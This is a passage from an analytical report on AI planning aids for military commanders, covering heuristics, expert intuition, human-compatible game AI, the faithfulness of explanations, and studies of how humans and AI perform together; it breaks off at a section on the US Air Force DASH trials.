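Nobody knows how many bombers the tree would catch, because the seven attack reports did not record whether the driver had obeyed signals or shown other signs of danger. A bomber with a passenger would always get past the first question. Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that the tree could be changed if attackers began to travel in pairs, but the change would come too late to protect the soldiers at the first checkpoint such a pair attacked.

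Still, this is the best military example of what heuristics can offer. The insight that bombers travel alone came from people reasoning about what an enemy would want, and seven thin reports could hardly have established it. But the tree corrects the checkpoint soldiers' method rather than copying it, because they had been relying on obedience alone.

### How experienced commanders decide

Recognition-primed decision, Gary Klein's account of how experts choose, is a different kind of human-like reasoning. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the study behind it. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies made decisions. Most commanders came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two.

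A fire commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, which brings a plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it would work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action. This is a form of satisficing, but experience determines which option comes up first, so the first is often good. Researchers have since found the same process in military command and on offshore oil platforms, and some developers have built planning software around it.

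The checkpoint tree uses only three facts, whereas recognition depends on an enormous store of patterns. A chess master knows an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 of them. A designer who wants software to "think like an expert" could be asking for either a very small program or a very large one. A neural network trained on millions of cases is arguably more like the fire commander than the checkpoint tree is.

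Field studies describe how experts decide, but they provide weaker evidence that experts decide well. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and they seldom compare an expert's choice with a formula's recommendation. A study of nurses in intensive care for newborns provides stronger evidence of good judgment. The nurses could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how at first, but through careful interviews researchers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

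*Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) found that a heuristic with three cues could predict about 80% of British Army experts' choices in infantry decisions. Software could evidently reproduce many of these choices. Whether it should depends on how good the choices were, which agreement with experts does not measure.

### Biases that might help win wars

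Dominic Johnson, a political scientist at Oxford, goes further and defends some of the biases themselves. In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), he argues that evolution kept them because they often helped people to compete. Overconfidence makes leaders bold and persistent and can intimidate rivals, and his main example is George Washington's persistence against poor odds in the American Revolution. Blaming an opponent's character for its hostile acts keeps a country on guard, which Johnson contrasts with Britain's excessive readiness to excuse Hitler in the 1930s. Favouring one's own group helps soldiers to fight for each other, and here he cites the cohesion of American forces in the Pacific during the Second World War. He accepts that the same biases do harm when they are too strong or appear in the wrong setting.

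A few historical cases can't establish how often boldness succeeds, and many overconfident commanders have lost. Johnson's argument also makes more sense for the people who fight than for the software that advises them. Suppose that missing a real attack does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. Then the alarm should sound whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A suspicious sentry who mistakes a 3% chance for 50% will rightly sound the alarm, but so will a program that reports 3% and sounds the alarm at anything above 2%. The program's estimate also remains usable for other decisions, such as whether to move the reserve.

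Morale is harder to deal with this way. A company that hears it has a 30% chance of success may fight less hard than one that expects to win, which would lower its chances and make the forecast less accurate. This is a reason to be careful about who sees the forecast, but the commander who decides whether to attack still needs an accurate one.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied experts who judged well, so they expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 paper together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a share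 price does not, because any reliable public clue would already have changed the price. In either case, the person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" lists war with poker as an environment that is both regular and uncertain, where better moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. The paper offers no evidence for classifying war this way, and war gives people fewer chances to learn than poker does. A poker player can play thousands of hands and soon learns who won each one. An officer may command in very few battles, and the result of each also depends on luck, weather and other units. The soldiers at the Afghan checkpoints had even less chance to learn. The reports contain about one attack for every 150 incidents, so a soldier could serve a whole tour without finding out whether disobedience was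 a good sign of a bomber.

The enemy also undermines the first condition by deliberately breaking patterns once they become apparent. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raises this as an objection to software that learns from past attacks, but it applies just as much to experienced officers, because an enemy can stage a situation that looks familiar.

Some intuitions within a headquarters deserve trust and others do not. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A logistics officer who has organised fifty night marches has probably learned to sense when a timetable is too tight. The same officer has had little chance to learn to predict what the enemy will do next week. Exercises against a live opponent can help, but they teach officers to beat that opponent, who may fight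 differently from the real enemy.

The practice and clear feedback that make intuition trustworthy can also produce the records from which a flexible model learns, which is a problem for anyone who wants software to copy expert intuition. An army that has kept records of those fifty marches and many others may not need to imitate the logistics officer. Intuition is most valuable where experience is plentiful but nobody has written down the cues, as with the nurses. For example, an officer may tell from a company commander's voice on the radio, which no database contains, that the company is close to exhaustion.

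### Rules that a machine selects

Designers can also derive the rule from data. Gigerenzer describes a method for predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court. A program selects the most useful facts, calculates a weight for each and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. It was given 64 facts about each defendant and produced a rule that uses only age and earlier failures to appear. A 25-year-old with no earlier failures scores 2, below the limit of 3.5, and would go free until the trial. The rule performed as well as complex models that used all 64 facts, and better than judges.

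This rule fits only one of the three meanings of "reasoning like a human", the one about giving reasons that people can follow. A judge could apply it in seconds and explain it to the defendant. But the program found it by searching a large set of records in a way no person would, and it leaves out the judges' errors.

Some advantages of heuristics do not carry over to software. An article from NDU Press (2019) argues for describing an operation with six factors rather than about thirty because officers can remember six, but a computer can easily handle thirty. The case for a short rule in software has to rest on its accuracy when data are scarce or conditions change, or on the commander's need to check it. A designer can test its accuracy by comparing it with a flexible model on cases from an exercise or campaign that was not used to build either one. Rare events such as the checkpoint attacks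 provide too few recorded outcomes for this test, and people who understand what the enemy is trying to do still have to choose the cues.

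## The case for reasoning that commanders can follow

*AI's Not to Reason Why (Because We Don't Know If It Can)* (Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, 2024) describes a practical problem for an officer at an Army workshop, who feared briefing a machine's plan without being able to explain the reasons for it.

Suppose an aid recommends that a battalion send its company to the bridge by the dirt track, although that route takes 120 litres more fuel than the company has. If the aid explains that an ambush has been reported on the road, the staff can question the report, ask the brigade for fuel, and switch back to the road if scouts find it clear. Without a reason, the staff can't tell what new information should change the plan. A neighbouring battalion that wanted the track for its own trucks would also have no reasoning to dispute.

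Some designers want an aid to fit the way people think, even where that thinking is flawed. They would accept slightly worse advice if staff could check it, defend it to their commander and coordinate it with other units.

### Building on officers' habits

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Congressional investigators suggested that stress may have contributed, and the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the aid the programme produced.

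The researchers began by studying how a ship's captain and tactical action officer judge unidentified aircraft. In 87% of their exchanges of information about the situation, the officers matched events to something they had seen before. In another 12%, they put together a story to explain events that fitted no pattern. The officers also made mistakes under pressure. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and held on to their first judgment of a threat regardless of later information.

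The officers still made the judgments, and the aid was meant to make this easier. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so the officers didn't have to remember its path. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming it carried a weapon, which a friendly aircraft could fly out and check.

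Eight experienced Navy teams each ran two simulated scenarios with an early version of the aid and two without it. With the aid, they identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams using the aid were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation.

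These are good results for a small trial, but Morrison and colleagues compared the aid with the Navy's existing displays and could not separate the effects of its panels. Clearer graphics might therefore explain much of the gain. The officers' reaction to one panel also counts against making software imitate them. The panel matched an aircraft against a template of known threats, as the officers usually did, and showed the fit with coloured squares. The officers disliked it, and the designers dropped it. The officers preferred the plot of the aircraft's path, which let them do the matching themselves.

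Other researchers have built the recognition into the software. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues tested agents called R-CAST, which follow Klein's account of how experts decide. Each agent stores past experiences, each linking cues to an expectation and an action. For example, if two crowds are close together, the agent expects them to move closer and raises an alert. If they move apart, it drops the alert and looks for a past experience that fits better. Its human partner can see which step it has reached and can overrule it.

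The experiment compared ten teams of two people with ten teams of one person and two agents. Nearly all the participants were officer cadets. Each team ran nine scenarios, scoring points for capturing insurgents, removing bombs and dispersing crowds while the type of task kept changing.

| How often the task changed | Two people | One person, two agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 4.75 | 5.73 | 21% |
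| Sometimes | 3.21 | 3.86 | 20% |
| Often | 2.02 | 2.83 | 41% |

The agents helped most when people were busiest. But they also used an ordinary formula to recommend which units to send, weighing each target's value against distance and the time left, and the teams without agents had no such help. Fan and colleagues did not test agents that reasoned differently, so the scores support giving busy officers software but don't show that it should work by recognition. *NDM-based cognitive agents for supporting decision-making teams* (2010) reports a later experiment with R-CAST. It concludes that agents were better at finding and filtering information, people were better at anticipating how a situation would develop, and a person choosing commands should not rely too heavily on the agent's advice.

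Software can imitate commanders' choices closely. Sokolowski's *Modeling the Decision Process of a Joint Task Force Commander* (2003) describes a recognition-based program meant to replace the officers who play senior commanders in simulated exercises. He asked thirty officers to plan an amphibious landing, and 21 chose the beach called Bravo, five chose Delta and four chose Charlie. In 200 runs of thirty decisions each, the program chose Bravo an average of 21.7 times per run, Delta 4.3 and Charlie 4.0. Five retired generals then tried to tell the program's decisions from the officers'. They declined to guess in 74 of 100 cases and were right in 15 of the other 26.

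Such a program is what an exercise needs, but it would make a strange adviser. When the landing force met unexpected resistance, 21 officers pressed on and nine withdrew. The program reproduced this disagreement too, withdrawing about eight times in 30. A commander who asked it once whether to withdraw would get an answer that depended partly on chance.

### Matching an aid to its user's priorities

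Officers with different priorities can disagree without either being mistaken. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for such decisions, where two experienced leaders might choose differently and there is often no single right answer (DARPA, 2022). DARPA's Matt Turek explains that the programme focuses on a specific kind of trust, the willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm (Turek, 2024).

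The first phase dealt with battlefield medics deciding whom to treat first. Researchers measure a medic's priorities, such as "affiliation focus", the tendency to favour casualties from the medic's own unit, and "merit focus", the weight the medic gives to a patient's responsibility for what happened. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that an algorithm then uses a language model to score how strongly each option reflects each priority, and simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the medic's profile.

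For example, a hypothetical medic scores 0.8 on affiliation and 0.3 on merit. Treating patient A first scores 0.9 on affiliation and 0.2 on merit, while treating patient B first scores 0.2 and 0.6. The differences from the medic's scores add up to 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, so the algorithm selects A for treatment first.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the latest results, from 64 military medical staff. The closer an algorithm's decisions were to a participant's own, the more the participant trusted it, but the correlation was only 0.22 or 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either a matched or an unmatched algorithm, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. That was the programme's target for its second phase, which has moved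 into cybersecurity. But because participants had to choose one of the algorithms, the result doesn't show how many would rather have kept the decision.

British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they judged was an AI. Not telling them beforehand helps separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, although medics using a real system would know it was an AI. The British government's announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), gives no results.

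McVay and colleagues measured trust and delegation, but no one has shown that patients would do better. The lack of such evidence may be acceptable where there is no right answer, but much of a battalion's planning involves questions that have one, such as whether a company will reach a bridge by 06:00. It makes sense to match an aid to the commander's view of how much risk the mission is worth, but matching it to the commander's estimate of how fast trucks drive at night would only reproduce any error in that estimate.

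### What compatibility is worth in games

In games, researchers can measure what a strong player loses by adapting to a weaker partner, and what the pair gains. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) teamed a strong chess engine with Maia, a weaker program trained to imitate human players, here at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. The strong engine therefore had to leave positions that Maia could handle, much as a headquarters has to issue a plan that a lieutenant can continue when the radio fails.

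The best of the adapted engines simulated the next two turns, allowing for either partner to move. Its team scored 66% against a team of the superhuman engine Leela and another copy of Maia, with draws counting as half a win. The same engine scored 14% when it played ordinary chess alone against Leela.

On average, each of the adapted engine's moves reduced its chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Each of its weak partner's moves reduced it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. The engine therefore played 0.21 points worse per move than Leela, while its partner played 0.84 points better than Leela's. Part of the difference between the partners came from traps the engine set for Leela's partner, a tactic that would help an army only if it could also predict the enemy's mistakes.

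Copying the weaker player did not work. In a second version of the game, the strong engine names the type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. When Hamade and colleagues let Maia choose both the piece type and the move, which removed all disagreement between the partners, the team scored only 40% against Leela's. Weakening a strong engine doesn't make it human-like either. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) found that weakened versions of Stockfish still matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones.

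All the weak partners in the team games were programs, so the result may not hold for people. The gain also shrank when the adapted engine had less information about its partner. Its median score was 53% with programs imitating 23 individual players. Engines designed to work with Maia lost when their partner was an equally weak engine with a very different style. An aid tuned to one operations officer might likewise work poorly for that officer's replacement.

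The board game Diplomacy provides evidence from real people. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and nearly always need each other's help to win. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Many of the best game-playing programs learned by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and keeps what works. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program can in principle approach a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. Cooperation removes that guarantee because partners can coordinate in many ways, and people use only a few of them. For example, copies of a program that had to invent a language together would almost certainly not invent English, so they could understand each other perfectly and still be unable to help an English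 speaker.

DORA, a program trained by self-play, had this problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did no better than average among programs trained on human play, while a single program trained on human play lost badly among copies of DORA. Neither style was simply better, because how well each did depended on the other players.

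Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human habits:

score = expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the program's probabilities of choosing each move, and τ is the probabilities estimated from records of human games. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, measures how far π departs from τ and is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

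Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but the program expects B to earn 0.1 more. The best compromise multiplies each human probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. When λ is 1, the program chooses B 11% of the time, hardly more than people do. When λ is 0.1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and when λ is 0.01, almost always.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, modeled the other players with values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some kept close to human habits and others did not. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so even a tiny expected gain could justify a move that people rarely make.

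A tournament with 62 human players had 200 games, each with one program and six of those players. An equal share of the points would have been 14% per player.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger human penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker human penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| DORA, self-play only | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. But its lead over DORA is much too large to be due to luck. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

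A battalion faces both kinds of game. A move that no officer would have thought of may be an advantage against the enemy. But neighbouring units and allies have to respond to the plan as intended, and a clever timetable is no use if it depends on signals they have never practised. For coordinating with them, the Diplomacy results are a good argument for software that can predict how people will act.

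### When a familiar style misleads

People may trust an aid more even when its advice has not improved. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. The experiments also found that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A fluent argument for taking the road is therefore most dangerous when the staff already prefers the road.

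The officer at the workshop also needs the explanation to be true, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation could be another hallucination. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the answer. Suppose the staff's notes mention that the colonel likes the road, and the model recommends the road "because it leaves 360 litres of fuel". The staff can delete the remark about the colonel and ask again several times, since a model's answers can vary even when the notes stay the same. If the recommendation usually switches to the track, the original recommendation depended on the colonel's preference and the explanation was unfaithful.

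An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. The road does leave 360 litres, and the officer can check that figure and defend it to the commander however the model reached its recommendation. Unfaithfulness becomes a problem when nobody can check the stated reason, as with "the enemy is unlikely to defend the bridge", or when the staff rely on that reason to predict what the model will recommend tomorrow. Kitware's design for the medics reduces the problem by using arithmetic that anyone can repeat to make the final choice. But a language model still produces the scores used in that arithmetic, and its written reasons for them may also be unfaithful.

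Some good advice may have no short explanation. Hamade and colleagues make this point about chess, where the reason a move is good can depend on a huge number of possible continuations. A headquarters that accepts only plans it can explain will sometimes reject the best one. Whether that matters depends on how much better the unexplained plan is, which a staff cannot easily find out before the battle.

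An aid that makes the same errors as its user has a more basic defect, which is that it cannot alert the user to those errors. Suppose an officer gets one yes-or-no question in five wrong. If an aid is wrong equally often but its errors are independent of the officer's, both will be wrong in 4% of cases, and they will disagree in 32%, which gives the staff a reason to look again. If the aid makes exactly the officer's errors, both will be wrong in 20% of cases, and the officer will probably find this aid more convincing than the first because the two never disagree.

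This is a strong objection to copying officers' conclusions, but a weaker one to using terms they understand. In their experiment, Park and colleagues asked 121 people to choose between AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with the children. One adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the decision those values favoured. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons, and a third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the third 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They were civilians facing questions with no correct answer, so a commander under fire may react differently. Still, the result suggests that an aid can contradict its user and still be consulted if it argues from what the user cares about. For a commander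 who wants to keep fuel in reserve, it could point out that the road he prefers leaves none if the enemy forces the 30 km detour.

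## The case for machines that supply options and criticism

When an aid warns a commander that the chosen road leaves no fuel after a detour, it adds a fact the commander had missed, without copying or replacing the commander's judgment. Some writers think most planning software should work like this, and that the choice between imitating people and correcting them is a false one. They think the machine should do what people do badly, such as coming up with a fourth plan late at night, and the commander should weigh the plans and choose.

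### An adviser that never gives one answer

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, call such software an option generator. It would sort through information quickly, offer several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and point out weak assumptions. They think the software would help most under stress, when people fixate on one threat or believe they have only two choices.

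The central rule for advocates of this approach is that the software must never offer only one option, because a single option from a machine carries too much authority. They also worry that if a system offers one target and innocent people die, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or a technician, and perhaps nobody would be held accountable. A person who has chosen between real alternatives is easier to hold responsible.

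One of French and Lindsay's examples is Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed a fellow marine. Researchers who studied the incident concluded that the marines missed visible signs, such as a car riding too high to be full of weapons. French and Lindsay imagine software reporting "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load," followed by a reminder of the rules on opening fire. They consider such a message neutral, but it includes a judgment the marines had to make, which was whether the car was civilian. If the software got that wrong, the message would mislead them about as much as a recommendation would.

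### Who does what best

Dividing work this way goes back at least to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, generalising from cases, and using judgment. Machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. Gallitelli divides planning similarly, with machines handling large volumes of data and people handling uncertainty, one-off events and ethical dilemmas.

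Such lists go out of date. Software now recognises many patterns better than people do. Fitts assigned calculation to machines, but Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models could not calculate reliably or reason properly about geography in experiments the US Army War College ran with Army staff officers. It is therefore more useful to ask what a particular system does well at present.

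People can also misjudge where a system's abilities end. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the work suited the AI. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less accurate.

### The body count

Robert McNamara, who became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought management methods from Ford to the Pentagon. Territory held was a poor measure of who was winning in Vietnam, so the Pentagon counted enemy dead. Gallitelli writes that units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and that the count could not measure the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. He cites a later finding by General Douglas Kinnard that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

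Gallitelli sees the same danger in COA-GPT, the experimental planning system, which scores plans by simulating them. A plan gains 10 points each time it destroys an enemy force or seizes key terrain, and loses 10 each time a friendly unit is lost or retreats. Suppose the mission is to take a bridge. A plan that takes it without a fight scores 10, but a plan that destroys four enemy units, loses one friendly unit and never reaches the bridge scores 30.

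The body count is a good argument against defining success by a convenient number, but a weaker one against calculation, because people chose that measure and falsified it. The Denver police avoided the same mistake by deciding what a bullet should achieve before anyone scored the bullets. A commander can likewise decide what a plan should achieve before anyone scores the plans.

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, thinks software tends to hide this choice of priorities. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), he describes how his team used language models to draft competing accounts of what the headquarters was for. Each draft was tidy but failed at a different point, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each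 with its own priorities.

This is close to what French and Lindsay wanted, except that the drafts were most useful for their flaws. Denzel also warns that a language model will readily produce a balanced plan in which every objective matters equally, and a busy staff may present it without noticing that nobody has decided what to give up. Denzel took part in the work he describes, and he doesn't compare the result with that of a team working by hand.

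### Judgment as something that needs practice

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff college, object in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* to relying on machines even when the machines are right. They draw on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what ought to be done in a particular situation. Aristotle thought people acquire good character by acting well repeatedly, much as they learn a craft. An officer who accepts sound advice every day without thinking it through is therefore practising deference, and may have little judgment to draw on when the network fails.

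In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) draw a similar argument from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to quickly grasp what matters in a confused situation. They argue that commanders develop this ability by making decisions themselves, and that heavy use of AI takes away the practice. They add that headquarters using similar models may all miss the same surprise.

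Neither article measures any loss of skill. French and Lindsay draw a partial parallel with the US Naval Academy, which dropped its course on navigating by the stars and later restored it. The Navy wanted a backup if satellite navigation failed, and it wanted sailors to be able to tell when their instruments were wrong. The second reason applies directly to a planning staff. The officers at Fort Polk caught march times that were off by up to an hour, and someone who had never calculated a march time would find such errors much harder to catch.

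The argument is weaker for predicting what the enemy will do, because officers rarely get the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs. Leaving that task to humans may preserve a skill that was never very good. Ringquist and Thompson propose training staffs both with and without AI, which makes most sense for work that officers can check, such as timetables and fuel.

### Whether two heads are better than the better one

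If people and machines have different strengths, they should do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half that spread.

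On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better partner alone (g) |
|---|---|
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

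Two of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design with different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people advised by the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

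The last two rows of the table seem to support having machines write options, but the gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The rows also count against leaving the choice to the commander, as the option-generator model does, because human-AI pairs lost accuracy when choosing between set options. However, in nearly all the experiments, the AI recommended an answer and a person made the final choice. Only three gave people and machines separate parts of the job in advance, which is too few to tell whether that works better.

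Most of those experiments used older AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, then checked samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better when the work was divided between them. This gives some support to Fitts's idea, although experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

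Poor training may explain part of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first review and found that only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and no study had varied the feedback to test its effect. A military staff can get such feedback on march times in training, but it will seldom learn whether a rejected plan would have worked.

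Being able to question the machine may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Talking to the stronger model raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points. The weaker model raised it by 16 points, even though it scored 39% alone and the people scored 55.5%. In a second dataset, people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. The two datasets used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not account for the whole difference, but the comparison is a reason to let officers argue with an aid instead of just reading its output.

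Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People got more from the model if they were better at working out what information it had. An army might therefore want to test officers for this skill before deciding who runs the planning software.

### Machines that argue back

Military staffs have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured plan. People often do this badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that they struggle to argue for views they don't hold. A captain who criticises the colonel's plan may also worry about being promoted, a concern that software doesn't have.

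Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate on groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Each group received recommendations from an AI system that was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such people out of its training data. In some discussions, a language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority of the group.

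A critic that argued against the majority made no significant difference. One that argued against the system's recommendation and replied to what people said made groups better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the improvement came mainly on ordinary cases, not on those the system had never been trained for, where a critic would have been most valuable. Groups with this critic made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so an army that chose its software by such ratings could easily reject the version that helped most.

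A machine critic may matter more where rank keeps people quiet. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment on groups with unequal power, in which a junior member said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." The effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort.

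A planning aid is also useless as a critic if it accepts everything it is told. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant false premises in a request and check whether the model flags them. A battalion could do the same by telling its aid that the company has 2,400 litres of fuel when the fuel report lists 1,800.

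An older method, analysis of competing hypotheses, tries to make people criticise their own reasoning. Developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA, it has an analyst list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose the enemy may either defend the bridge or blow it up and leave. Explosives under the bridge fit both explanations, so they do little to show which is right, while fresh trenches are evidence against leaving. The method is supposed to reduce confirmation bias.

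The method has done poorly in trials. In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues compared about fifty intelligence analysts, some trained in the method and others using no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. When the researchers adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged them, the error fell by 61%. A second analysis of the same kind of task found mixed evidence that the method reduced the bias. It also found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps.

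Software could at least make sure that nobody skips a step. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues) adapts the method for groups of AI agents, but does not test whether it helps human analysts. For now, the trial with analysts favours software that corrects their arithmetic over software that only organises their thinking.

### Who cuts twenty plans to three

A commander offered a choice between the road and the track may never ask whether another company is closer to the bridge. Whoever writes the options makes part of the decision. The rule against offering only one option does not solve this, because a program can satisfy it with one good plan and two hopeless ones. Human staffs already do this when they pad a briefing with a "throw-away" option. Officers can partly protect themselves by writing down their own options before they see the machine's.

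More options also take more work to compare. Gallitelli notes that a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT can produce dozens. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in one US Air Force planning framework, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If war-gaming each option takes half an hour, twenty options take ten hours, but the battalion in the bridge mission has only four. The list therefore has to be cut, and if the software cuts it, the software will have made most of the choice before the commander sees anything.

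Time pressure can keep people from using the options and criticism a machine supplies. Ringquist and Thompson describe Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, where by late 2023 people were treating its output as a recommendation to strike within twenty seconds or less. Nobody can weigh several alternatives in that time, even if the rules require human control.

Even a commander who has time may choose badly. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a unit will arrive on time, and gets 80 right. The commander overrules it on 20 of them. If the commander is right in 12 of those cases, the total rises to 84, but if the commander is right in only eight, it falls to 76. Overruling the aid helps only if the commander is right in more than half of those cases, which a staff can find out by recording each one and checking it after the exercise. If officers usually make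 the forecast worse, there is little reason to let them change it without new information. They would still have to decide whether arriving on time is worth the risk to the company, because that can't be settled from past forecasts.

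## Do machines make better plans than human staffs?

How often officers should overrule a planning aid depends partly on whether its plans are better than theirs. The most direct comparisons come from two-week US Air Force trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force said that in the first trial, in 2025, AI sped up planning sevenfold with no more mistakes than people made. The next two trials compared the plans in more detail.

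### Two trials in 2025

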